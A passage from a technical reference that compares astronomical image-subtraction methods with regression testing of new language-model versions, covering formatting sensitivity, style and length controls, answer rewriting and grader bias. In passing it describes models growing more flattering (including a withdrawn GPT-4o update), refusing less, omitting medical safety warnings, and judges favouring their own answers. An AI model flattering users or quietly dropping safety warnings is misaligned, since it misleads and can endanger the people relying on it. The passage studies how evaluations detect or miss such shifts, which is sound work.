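The revised study has more cases like this. In one test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version consistently wrote "[Yes]" where the March version had written "[yes]". A grader that ignored capitals would presumably have found almost no change. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions through LangChain, a popular software framework, and its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Part of that gain may also be due to formatting. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March version found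 the right answer but gave it in a format LangChain could not read.

Other changes in the study don't depend on formatting, though whether they are regressions depends on the standard. Between March and June, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of survey questions on which it gave an opinion fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its score on a medical licensing exam fell by 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers had changed, so the new version had corrected some errors while making others. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drifts happen. That message has held up well, but the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics has not, at least in the form most people heard.

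### When the input shifts

All of this assumes that both versions received the same input, but other parts of the input may differ even when the tester's text is identical.

Software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers for where the user's text begins and ends. Model families have their own templates, and a new version may come with a new one. A tester who uses the old template on the new version tests it in a format it was not trained on. It is usually better to give each version its own template and keep only the user's text fixed, since that is what users will experience. Customers of closed models have less control. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided these models in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* because the companies process prompts in undisclosed ways and may route them to different models.

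A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, causes a subtler problem. If it needs 20% more tokens for the same text, a 500-token limit cuts answers off about 17% earlier, and some will lose their last line, which often contains the final answer.

System prompts change between versions too. Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in its Claude chat service, and Willison (2026), a software developer, used them to list the changes between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Comparing those two versions in the chat service therefore means comparing two system prompts as well as two models. A tester with API access can separate the two effects by running all four combinations of model and prompt. Suppose the old model refuses 4% of requests with the old system prompt and 9% with the new one, while the new model refuses 5% and 10%. The system prompt then accounts for five points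 of the six-point increase, and the model for one.

Reasoning settings are harder to match. Many models now reason before they answer, and users can choose how much. A "medium" setting may allow far more reasoning in one version than in the next, so a tester has to decide whether to hold the label, the number of tokens or the cost constant. As the happy-number example shows, the amount of written reasoning can decide the result.

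### How far formatting moves scores

Many tests put a few solved examples before the real question. Su and colleagues varied only the character that separates those examples, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its gap comes largely from one or a few very bad choices.

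Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models the same questions from seven tests, with instructions to answer in five different formats. The average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 22 for Mistral 7B, 55 for Gemma 2 9B and 76 for Phi-4. Most of these differences came from answers that the grading software could not read. When the prompt asked for JSON, a strict data format, Phi-4 put formatting marks before 85% of its answers, and its accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited answers to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off and made the gaps larger than they would be in normal use.

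Typical effects are smaller than these extremes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites work by Sclar and others in which formatting changed GPT-3.5's scores by as much as 56 points on some tasks, but by a median of 6.4. Stronger models may be less sensitive. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the effect shrank with capability but did not disappear. But Su and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B no steadier than the 8B model. None of these measurements includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain.

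Using one fixed format for both versions does not solve the problem, because the format may affect each version differently. Suppose the old version scores 80% in format A and 70% in format B, and the new one scores 72% and 82%. A tester who uses only A would report a loss of eight points, while one who uses only B would report a gain of twelve. Testing both versions in several formats would reveal the disagreement, but it would take several times as many runs. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers at least publish the exact template, the settings and the number of variants they tried. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from tests of ability, and that nobody should assume safety tests are equally sensitive without checking.

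### A dipole test for prompts

Astronomers can recognise many registration errors because a misaligned star leaves a dark spot next to an equally strong bright one in the difference image. A tester could look for a similar pairing of losses and gains in groups of near-identical prompts. If the new version fails on one wording of a question that the old version got right, but succeeds on another that the old version got wrong, its behaviour may have shifted without getting worse overall. This is a proposal, as no published work seems to have tried it.

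For each group of prompts, let $G$ be the gains and $L$ the losses, both in percentage points. The balance is

$$B = \frac{G-L}{G+L}$$

which is −1 for a pure loss, +1 for a pure gain and 0 for a perfect dipole. In the revised ChatGPT study, GPT-4 lost 95.2 points on primes and gained 29.4 on composites, so $B$ is −0.53, about halfway between a dipole and a pure loss. With Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites it would be close to zero, because the March version got nearly all of them wrong and the June version got nearly all of them right. The result therefore depends heavily on which prompts the tester counts as neighbours.

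The test also lacks the physical basis it has in astronomy. A star that moves stays equally bright, so the two halves of its dipole cancel. Nothing keeps a language model's total number of correct answers constant between versions. The closest case is a set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", where a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" scores 50% both times.

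Random sampling can also produce dipoles. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of passing each of two prompts, then in one-eighth of comparisons between two single runs, one prompt will show a gain and the other a loss. A tester would have to repeat the runs before drawing any conclusion from the pattern.

Even a genuine dipole may reflect a harmful change. Suppose a model judges whether two medicines are safe to take together, on a test set where half the pairs are safe. If the old version always answered "no" and the new one always answers "yes", the gains and losses cancel. But the old version's mistakes kept people from combining safe pairs, while the new version's mistakes could poison them. A tester should therefore label such a group of flips as balanced, but never discard the group for that reason.

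## Matching overall sharpness and overall style before subtracting

Two aligned images of an unchanged star still don't cancel if the air was steadier on one night than on the other. Suppose that in a row of five pixels in the reference image, a star puts 100 units of light into the middle pixel, so the row reads 0, 0, 100, 0, 0. The new image is blurrier, and something faint has appeared at its right edge, so the row reads 0, 25, 50, 25, 10. Plain subtraction gives 0, +25, −50, +25, +10. The unchanged star causes the three largest residuals, while the real change leaves only +10.

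The remedy is to blur the reference before subtracting it. If half of each pixel's light stays in place and a quarter moves to each neighbour, the reference becomes 0, 25, 50, 25, 0, and the difference is 0, 0, 0, 0, +10. The weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 are the matching kernel. They are hard to find because nobody knows in advance how the blur differs between nights.

### Fitting the kernel

Tomaney and Crotts, who made the first attempt at image subtraction, compared the Fourier transforms of a bright star in the two images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Blurring multiplies each wave by a number, so dividing one transform by the other should give the kernel. But the finest waves are mostly noise, so the division is unreliable for them. Alard and Lupton also objected that the method ignored most of the data, since even a star in a dense crowd carries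 some information about the blur. They fitted the kernel to all the pixels instead.

In the notation of Alard, in *Image subtraction with non-constant kernel solutions*, $R$ is the reference image, $I$ the new image and $K$ the kernel. Blurring the reference is a convolution, written $R \otimes K$. For a single row of pixels it is

$$[R\otimes K](x)=\sum_u R(x-u)\,K(u)$$

The software looks for the kernel that makes the blurred reference as close as possible to the new image, by minimising the sum of squared differences over all pixels $i$:

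$$\sum_i \big([R\otimes K](x_i,y_i)-I(x_i,y_i)\big)^2$$

It cannot try every possible shape, so Alard and Lupton write the kernel as a weighted sum of fixed shapes, called basis functions:

$$K(u,v)=\sum_n a_n K_n(u,v)$$

Convolution acts on each term separately, so $R\otimes K$ is the sum of the terms $a_n\,(R\otimes K_n)$. The software can therefore blur the reference once with each shape and then work out how much of each blurred copy to add. Setting the derivative with respect to every $a_i$ to zero turns this into a system of linear equations, $M\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{B}$, with

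$$M_{ij}=\int \frac{[R\otimes K_i]\,[R\otimes K_j]}{\sigma^2}\,dx\,dy \qquad B_i=\int \frac{I\,[R\otimes K_i]}{\sigma^2}\,dx\,dy$$

The matrix $M$ holds the overlaps between the blurred copies, and $\mathbf{B}$ holds the overlap of each copy with the new image. Dividing by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives noisy pixels less weight.

The five-pixel row can be solved by hand with three basis functions that move all the light one pixel left, leave it in place, or move it one pixel right. The blurred copies are then (0, 100, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 100, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 100, 0). They don't overlap, so with noise of 1 in every pixel, $M$ has 10,000 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of $\mathbf{B}$ are 2,500, 5,000 and 2,500. Dividing them by 10,000 gives the right weights, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

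These weights add up to 1 because the star is equally bright in both images. If thin cloud had halved the light in the new image, they would add up to 0.5, so the same fit also matches the brightness scale. Moonlight, for example, can make the sky background differ too. Alard and Lupton model this background difference as a polynomial in $x$ and $y$ and solve for its coefficients together with the kernel's.

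For real images, they use bell curves (Gaussians) multiplied by polynomials:

$$K_n(u,v)=u^p\,v^q\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

A plain Gaussian blurs equally in every direction, and the polynomials let the kernel stretch or lean to one side. In their main test, Alard and Lupton used three Gaussians with widths $\sigma_n$ of 1, 3 and 9 pixels and polynomials of up to degree 6, 4 and 2 respectively, which gives 28 + 15 + 6 = 49 coefficients.

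### The test on crowded star fields

The fit relies on most of the scene being unchanged. This is a safe assumption for stars, since most vary by no more than 1 or 2%, according to Alard and Lupton. The few that vary more can still distort the fit, so the software subtracts once, drops every pixel in the result that differs from zero by more than three times the noise, and fits again. Alard and Lupton usually ran four rounds of this.

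They tried the method on 86 images of a field two degrees from the centre of the Milky Way, taken by OGLE, a survey that monitors dense star fields for changes in brightness. They used the sharpest image as the reference. Star widths ranged from 0.7 to 2.5 arcseconds across the set, and in some images the stars were visibly elongated.

To judge the result, they computed the reduced chi-squared, which is roughly the average squared residual divided by the squared noise expected from photon counts. A value of 1 means that only noise is left. In their example field it was 1.05 after they cut out a small area around a variable star at the centre, so imperfect matching added only about 5% to the variance. They found residuals close to the expected noise in all 86 images.

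Blur can also vary across an image, so Alard and Lupton cut the image into blocks of 128 by 256 pixels and fitted a separate kernel to each. Alard later let the coefficients $a_n$ vary smoothly with position, which took only 20 to 30% more computing time. On larger pieces of the OGLE images, the reduced chi-squared was 1.19 with a single kernel and 1.04 with a varying kernel.

### When the kernel is too flexible

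A kernel with too much freedom can erase a real new source from the difference. In the row of five pixels, suppose the kernel could also move light two pixels to the right. The best value for the extra weight would be 0.1, because a tenth of the star's 100 units equals the 10 units at the edge. The difference would then be zero everywhere, including at the new source.

This effect shrinks when the image contains more stars. If there are 100 equally bright stars and only one has a new neighbour, the extra weight falls to 0.001, and 9.9 of the 10 units remain after the subtraction.

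A flexible kernel can absorb noise in the same way. When a least-squares fit has $p$ free coefficients and $N$ pixels of pure noise, it leaves on average a fraction $1-p/N$ of the noise variance. For 49 coefficients and the 32,768 pixels of one OGLE block, the loss is about 0.15%, which is negligible. The loss becomes serious when the fit has few pixels. Becker, Homrighausen and colleagues (2012), in *Regularization Techniques for PSF-Matching Kernels. I. Choice of Kernel Basis*, fitted kernels to individual stars. With 31 Gaussian terms, the variance of the residuals was 1.01 times the expected noise. When they gave each of the 361 pixels in a 19-by-19 kernel its own coefficient, the variance fell to 0.79 times the expected noise because the kernel was reproducing some of the noise.

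Their solution was regularisation, which means adding a penalty for rough kernels. The equations become

$$(M+\lambda H)\,\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{B}$$

where $H$ measures how sharply each kernel pixel differs from its neighbours and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=1$ the variance was 0.94. A much weaker penalty (0.01) let the noise back in, with a variance of 0.81, and a much stronger one (100) made the kernel too smooth to match the stars, with a variance of 1.35.

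To choose $\lambda$, Becker and colleagues used the kernel fitted to one star to subtract a nearby star. The kernel with no penalty did best on its own star and by far the worst on the neighbour. They recommend values between 0.1 and 1.0 but expect the best choice to depend on the data.

Fourier-space methods mainly improve speed. The software of Hu and colleagues solves the same kind of least-squares problem on the Fourier transforms of the images, where convolution becomes multiplication. On images from the Dark Energy Camera, subtraction took about one second on a fast graphics processor, versus 15 seconds for a widely used Alard–Lupton-type program on a conventional processor. But the software's very flexible kernel has no penalty for roughness, so the software has to mask sources that don't fit. The fit also gives noisy pixels as much weight as clean ones.

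Methods that blur only the reference need it to be the sharper image, and they work poorly when the stars in the two images are stretched in different directions. Yuan and Akerlof (2008), in *Astronomical Image Subtraction by Cross-Convolution*, therefore blur both images until they match. Because any two images look alike once they are blurred enough, they add a penalty on the width of both kernels so that the software blurs no more than it has to. In five months of searching, their system found all 13 supernovae reported in its fields, although it missed one until they adjusted a setting. The method of Zackay and his co-authors also treats the two images symmetrically but computes the blurring from known PSFs.

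### Regression on length and style

A new model version can also differ from the old one in style on every prompt. Its answers may be longer, have more headings and bullet points, or sound more cheerful. If any of this affects the grader's scores, nearly every prompt will show a difference, and a few serious regressions will be hard to find among them.

The closest relative of the kernel fit is a regression. Let $d_i$ be the new version's grade on prompt $i$ minus the old version's, and let $z_i$ be the difference in length between the two answers. The tester fits

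$$d_i=\alpha+\gamma z_i+e_i$$

by least squares. Here $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the grade, $\alpha$ is a shift common to all prompts, much like the sky background, and $e_i$ is what remains after the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 2, an answer with $z_i=0.2$ should gain half a point. If it loses 1.5 points instead, the remainder is −2, and the tester should read it.

The best-known adjustments of this kind come from leaderboards, which compare different companies' models. *AlpacaEval* uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used regression to remove the influence of length from these judgements. The adjusted scores agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, and developers gained less by making their models wordy. But Arena's voters also liked long answers,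 which makes agreement with their votes weaker evidence that the adjustment worked.

Arena's own team showed this in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, started from the usual statistical model of such votes, in which each AI model has a strength $\beta$ and the probability that A beats B depends on $\beta_A-\beta_B$. They added style terms to that difference:

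$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z)}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. The length entry is the difference divided by the sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

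Other leaderboards and studies have since made similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) reports that style control also changes the ranking of models that answer questions about images.

None of this shows that regression removes only style. Li and colleagues note that their data are observational, and that an answer with step-by-step reasoning is likely to be both longer and better. If a new version reasons less, its answers get shorter and worse together, and the regression may attribute the drop in quality to length.

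With only two versions, if the new one lengthens every answer by the same proportion, $z_i$ is the same on every prompt and no calculation can separate $\gamma$ from $\alpha$. Astronomers similarly cannot determine the kernel from a patch of sky with no stars. A tester with several archived answers per prompt could instead estimate $\gamma$ from the old version alone, since its answers to the same prompt vary in length. The estimated effect could still arise because longer answers are better, but the update could not have caused it.

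Too many style terms cause the same problems as too flexible a kernel. With 100 prompts and 20 terms, the fit removes about a fifth of the noise variance, so the remainders understate the noise. The fit can also hide a real change completely. If only one prompt differs in the number of tables, a coefficient for tables will fit that prompt exactly, and its remainder will be zero even if the new answer recommends a fatal dose. Becker's neighbour test carries over well to this problem. The equivalent is to fit the coefficients on half of the prompts, apply them to the other half, and drop any terms that don't help there.

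### Rewriting both answers in one style

A tester can also adjust the answers instead of the grades. A short program can strip headings, bold marks and bullet points without changing the words, though code and tables need more care because their layout can carry meaning. Tone and wordiness are harder to remove, and the usual approach is to have another language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style. This resembles Yuan and Akerlof's method and carries the same risk of going too far. If both answers are cut to a single sentence, they will match closely but may both have lost important content.

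Rewriting a text removes only some of its style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could still tell which model had written a text after another model had paraphrased or translated it, and could do so less accurately after the text had been summarised. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how much models favour their own answers when they act as judges. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the measured favouritism from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B model. Some of the remaining favouritism may come from the content of the answers.

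A rewriter can also damage the content. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, had a model restyle descriptions of scientific ideas and asked two people to check 320 of the results. The model preserved the substance in 93.1% of them. The rate was highest for simple paraphrases (97.5%) and lowest when the model added grand claims of vision and novelty (87.5%). It was 95% for the 40 examples rewritten into plain language, which is the style a tester would want.

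Even a small rewriting error rate can damage many answers across a whole prompt set. If 5% of rewrites change the substance and the errors are independent, about 98 of 1,000 pairs will contain at least one damaged answer (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%). The example at the start of this reference had only 40 real losses in 1,000 prompts. Many of the damaged answers would keep the same grade, but the rewriter could easily create as many false regressions as the update created real ones.

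Some of this damage cancels if the tester puts both answers through the same rewriter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *RATE* for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. To measure how much one attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score, they asked GPT-4o to flip the sentiment of a text and change nothing else. GPT-4o made other changes too, and nearly always corrected typing errors. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measured the combined effect of sentiment and better spelling.

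Reber and colleagues rewrote the text a second time to restore its original sentiment, then compared the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so spelling doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The researchers prove that the estimate is right on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score.

A version test should rewrite both versions' answers or neither. If the rewriter's corrections add 0.3 points to any answer, rewriting only the new answers creates a false gain of 0.3 on every prompt, while rewriting both creates none. However, the corrections may not help both versions equally. If the old version spelled well and the new one makes mistakes, the corrections help only the new answers and remove the regression before grading.

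### Graders told to ignore form

The easiest method is to leave the answers unchanged and tell the grader to judge only their content. This matters most when the grader is a language model, because such graders can strongly favour one style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup that chat windows turn into headings and lists. Each grader's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

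Readers might find markdown clearer, in which case the graders would be right to prefer it. Soumik checked this by having two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five graders chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the gap is large.

Asking the graders to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before grading or telling the grader to disregard it, but he did not test that instruction.

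Ji and colleagues tested something close to it. They took 600 research ideas and produced 15 variants of each, some with only the style changed and others with the substance weakened or improved. Judges scored the variants directly, after a prompt to consider the influence of style, or with notes on the style of each text. The notes were written by either a general language model or a small model trained for the purpose, and included the type of style and instructions for allowing for it. The averages below cover four general-purpose judges, each with and without background literature.

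| What the judge received | Average score change from style alone (lower is better) | Stronger idea scored higher | Strong but plain idea beat weak but polished one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| A prompt to consider style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Style notes from a general model | 1.00 | 56% | 85% |
| Style notes from a trained model | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

The prompt made almost no difference on average, though it made all three measures worse for one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B. The notes from a general model made judges much better at resisting polished nonsense, but also made their scores vary almost twice as much with style. Ji and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, since a judge that is told an idea is written in an inflated style may mark the idea down for it.

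The trained model did best, but even it barely reduced the effect of style on scores. Most of its benefit came from recognizing substance better. It learned from kinds of restyling the researchers had defined, so a tester shouldn't assume it would work equally well on chat answers with a different stylistic habit.

OpenReviewer, one of the judges in the study, is a model trained to review scientific papers. Its scores hardly changed with style when it also received a fixed set of background papers. But it never scored the stronger idea higher either, because it gave nearly everything the same score. A grader like that would pass any test of style bias and find no regressions. Anyone who chooses a grader because style doesn't affect its scores should first check that it still gives worse answers lower scores.

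### When the overall shift is the harm

All these methods assume that a change affecting every answer is a nuisance. In astronomy this is nearly always right. If every star in a field appears 5% brighter than last month, the cause is clearer air or a longer exposure, because thousands of unrelated stars do not brighten together. The kernel corrects for this with weights that add up to 1.05, leaving a blank difference image without hiding any real change in the stars.

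With language models, the shift is often part of the behaviour itself. Suppose a grader rates how much each answer flatters the user, on a scale from 0 to 10. Between two versions, flattery rises by 0.5 on all 100 prompts and by a further 2 on three of them. The average rise is

$$0.5+\frac{3\times 2}{100}=0.56$$

If a tester subtracts this as a fitted offset, the remainders are −0.06 on 97 prompts and +1.94 on the other three. The report then lists three regressions but not the general rise. Clipping makes this worse. The three large remainders are more than three times the spread of all the remainders, so the software drops those prompts and fits again. The offset is then exactly 0.5, and the other 97 remainders are exactly zero.

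This seems to me the most serious weakness of the whole analogy.

A general rise in flattery can matter more than three bad answers, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The fit cannot distinguish such a rise from a change in the use of bullet points, because the equations are the same whichever caused the offset.

Existing style controls already come close to removing such changes. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to Arena's regression, with tone divided into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued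 Claude 3.7 rose. This adjustment makes sense for finding the most capable model, but it removes much of what a tester checking for flattery needs to see.

Correcting for style could also hide a change in refusals. Li and colleagues suggest that words associated with refusal could serve as another style feature. In a comparison of two versions, a term for that feature could absorb a general change in how often the model turns down dangerous requests. Dunlap's thesis includes VibeCheck, a tool that finds the qualities on which two models' answers differ and uses a panel of language models to measure them. In a VibeCheck comparison with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B was funnier, used more formatting and commented much less on ethics. A tester who treated all of these differences as style would subtract the difference in ethical commentary along with those in humour and formatting.

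A regression produces coefficients as well as remainders, so the tester can keep the fitted shift and report it. In the flattery example, the report would first give the overall rise of about half a point across the whole prompt set, then list the three prompts where flattery had risen much further. The overall rise is also easier to measure than a rise on a single prompt. If each prompt's difference has noise of 1 point, the average over 100 prompts has noise of only 0.1, so a rise of 0.5 that would be undetectable on one prompt is clear in the average.

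Astronomers can check a fit by looking at the kernel. Alard and Lupton print the fitted kernel beside the difference image, and Becker and colleagues could tell from a kernel's ragged appearance that the fit had gone wrong. For language models, a number alone is rarely enough, and the tester should also read a sample of answers from ordinary prompts with remainders near zero. A tool like VibeCheck can help by suggesting names for what has changed. It also seems wise to decide before the fit which attributes count as form. Bold text could go on that list, but warmth, confidence and refusals should stay off it until someone has checked them against a stated standard.

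Reporting the shift can still leave the harm hidden, because the tester's label for the coefficient may not describe it. Suppose a new version leaves out the safety warnings in its medical answers. The answers become shorter, their grades fall, and the regression shows that shorter answers get lower grades. The tester then reports that the new version is more concise and that this explains the lower grades. Every number in the report is correct, but a reader would not learn that the warnings are missing.

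The same average shift can also do far more harm on some prompts than on others. An extra half point of flattery hardly matters when a user asks for a birthday poem, but it could matter a great deal when someone says they plan to stop taking their medication. Fitting separate shifts for medical, creative and other prompts, much as Alard let the kernel vary across an image, would show where flattery had risen most, but not where it does the most damage. Adding groups also leaves fewer prompts for estimating each shift.

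## The noise of a difference image and the detection threshold

After subtraction, the software has to separate real changes from random noise. Rubin Observatory sets its detection threshold at five times the noise (5σ), so the threshold is only as accurate as the noise estimate. If that estimate is 20% too low, a peak reported at 5σ is actually at 4σ.

Matching the blur can cause this error. Suppose every pixel in both images has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the software blurs the reference with the kernel 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of three, so its variance falls to 0.375 (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), and the difference image has a variance of 1.375 per pixel instead of 2. But neighbouring pixels now share some of their noise, so they tend to be too high or too low together. When detection software adds up neighbouring pixels to find faint sources,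 the shared noise adds up too. Over many pixels, the true noise is 1.21 times the value calculated from the single-pixel variance (√(2/1.375)), so a threshold meant to be 5σ is about 4.1σ.

Slater, Jurić and colleagues (2016), in *False Positive Rates in the LSST Image Differencing Pipeline*, found this problem when they ran an early version of Rubin's software on images from the Dark Energy Camera and got about 100 times as many detections as random noise should produce. They attributed the excess mainly to correlated noise, which had let through many peaks between 4σ and 5σ. To remove these, they measured the brightness at each detected position in the two original images and kept only differences that still reached 5σ. In one exposure this cut the detections from 8,335 per square degree to 1,035. According to *The Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer (GOTO) data pipeline and workflow*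 (2026), the GOTO survey still runs a similar check, discarding any candidate that falls below 5σ in the unsubtracted new image.

### The method of Zackay, Ofek and Gal-Yam

Zackay and colleagues start from the noise and derive the subtraction from it. They compare two hypotheses about a reference image $R$ and a new image $N$. Under the null hypothesis, $\mathcal{H}_0$, both show the same sky:

$$R = F_r\,T\otimes P_r+\epsilon_r \qquad N = F_n\,T\otimes P_n+\epsilon_n$$

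Here $T$ is the true, unblurred sky, which nobody knows. $P_r$ and $P_n$ are the PSFs of the two images, $F_r$ and $F_n$ are their flux zero points, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_n$ are random noise with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_n$. Under the alternative, $\mathcal{H}_1$, the new image also contains a source of brightness $\alpha$ at position $q$:

$$N = F_n\,(T+\alpha\,\delta_q)\otimes P_n+\epsilon_n$$

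where $\delta_q$ is an image with 1 at position $q$ and 0 everywhere else.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed images under $\mathcal{H}_1$ divided by their probability under $\mathcal{H}_0$. By a theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, no test with the same false-alarm rate finds more real sources than a threshold on this ratio. The ratio depends on the unknown sky $T$, but the reference image provides a noisy estimate of it. Zackay and his co-authors therefore calculate the probability of the new image given the reference.

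The result is simplest in Fourier transforms, marked with hats. Write $b_r=F_r\widehat{P_r}$ and $b_n=F_n\widehat{P_n}$ for the blur of each image scaled by its zero point, and let

$$\widehat{V}=\sigma_n^2|b_r|^2+\sigma_r^2|b_n|^2$$

The difference image $D$ and the score image $S$ are then

$$\widehat{D}=\frac{b_r\widehat{N}-b_n\widehat{R}}{\sqrt{\widehat{V}}} \qquad \widehat{S}=\widehat{D}\;\frac{\overline{b_r b_n}}{\sqrt{\widehat{V}}}$$

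where the bar means the complex conjugate. The numerator of $D$ blurs each image with the other's PSF, so the unchanged sky cancels exactly. $\widehat{V}$ is the noise variance of that numerator for each wave, from coarse to fine. Dividing by its square root gives every wave the same amount of noise, which removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

The score $S$ is the part of the log-likelihood ratio that depends on the data, divided by $\alpha$. The paper prints the ratio inverted, but its final formula is positive for a new source, as here. To compute $S$, the software slides the expected shape of a point source across $D$ and measures how well it fits at each position. It then looks for peaks and troughs in $S$ and divides each by the standard deviation of $S$ to get its significance.

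These formulas become familiar when the two images are equally sharp and equally bright. With $P_r=P_n$ and $F_r=F_n$, the zero points cancel. If the PSF is also a centred, symmetric bell curve, its Fourier transform is positive everywhere and cancels too, leaving

$$D=\frac{N-R}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_r^2}}$$

This is an ordinary z-score, the difference divided by its standard deviation. In the earlier supernova example, $D$ is 4.2 with a single exposure as the reference and 5.7 with ten.

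The score also uses the light in the surrounding pixels. Suppose a new source gives z-scores of 2.25, 4.5 and 2.25 in three neighbouring pixels, matching a PSF of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. No single pixel reaches 5, but their combined score does:

$$\frac{0.25\times2.25+0.5\times4.5+0.25\times2.25}{\sqrt{0.25^2+0.5^2+0.25^2}}=5.5$$

A cosmic ray that gives 4.5 in the middle pixel and nothing beside it scores only 3.7.

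The proof that this is the best possible test assumes that the images line up, that their noise is Gaussian, uncorrelated and mainly from the sky background, and that astronomers know the PSFs, noise levels, backgrounds and zero points. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and at bright stars the noise clearly doesn't come mainly from the sky background.

Zackay and his co-authors criticise Alard and Lupton's method because it leaves correlated noise and has no simple formula for setting a detection threshold. They also object that swapping the two images changes more than the sign of the result, although the problem is symmetric. They simulated images of 100 stars, with nine new sources in one image, and made the stars in that image 1.5 times as wide. All the peaks above 5σ in $S$ were new sources. Alard and Lupton's software worked well when it blurred the sharper image,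 but left rings around stars when it matched the blurrier image to the sharper one. When the stars in the two images were stretched in different directions, it left rings whichever image it matched to the other.

### Why Rubin Observatory uses a different method

Rubin Observatory nevertheless uses Alard and Lupton's method, with a correction from Reiss and Lupton (2016), in *Implementation of Image Difference Decorrelation*. After subtraction, the software multiplies each wave in the difference image by

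$$\widehat{\psi}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_r^2|\widehat{K}|^2}}$$

where $\widehat{K}$ is the Fourier transform of the matching kernel. The kernel 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 leaves the coarsest waves alone, so for them the factor is 1. It completely removes the finest wave, which alternates between high and low from one pixel to the next. If both images are equally noisy, the correction multiplies that wave by 1.41 and so restores the missing noise.

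In Reiss and Lupton's simulation, each image had a noise variance of 0.04, so the difference image should have had a variance of 0.08. It had 0.045 before the correction and 0.078 after it. On a real image from the Dark Energy Camera, the correction reduced the number of detections at 5σ from 395 to 50. Rubin's software previously used a threshold of 5.5σ to limit such false detections. On simulated images, the corrected result was almost identical to that of Zackay and his co-authors.

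The choice between the two methods was therefore mostly practical. Bellm (2022), in *Alert Production Readiness*, slides for the project's science team, notes that the corrected Alard–Lupton method does not need the PSFs and copes better with missing pixels and with blur that varies across an image, though it still needs special treatment when the new image is sharper than the reference. Bosch (2023), in *Practical, nearly-proper image subtraction, yet again*, adds that small PSF errors cause artefacts in the method of Zackay and his co-authors, and that good PSFs can be hard to obtain in crowded fields. Reiss (2017), in *State of image subtraction in the LSST stack*, reports that an earlier trial at Rubin produced fringes around bright stars, possibly due to poor settings in the software that measured the PSFs.

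The Large Array Survey Telescope instead uses the method of Zackay and his co-authors, as described in *The Large Array Survey Telescope-Pipeline. II. Image Subtraction and Transient Detection* (2026).

### A higher threshold where misalignment matters

The score $S$ underestimates the noise near bright stars. They have more photon noise than empty sky, and even a slight registration error leaves a dipole there. Zackay and his co-authors therefore divide the score by a separate noise estimate for each position:

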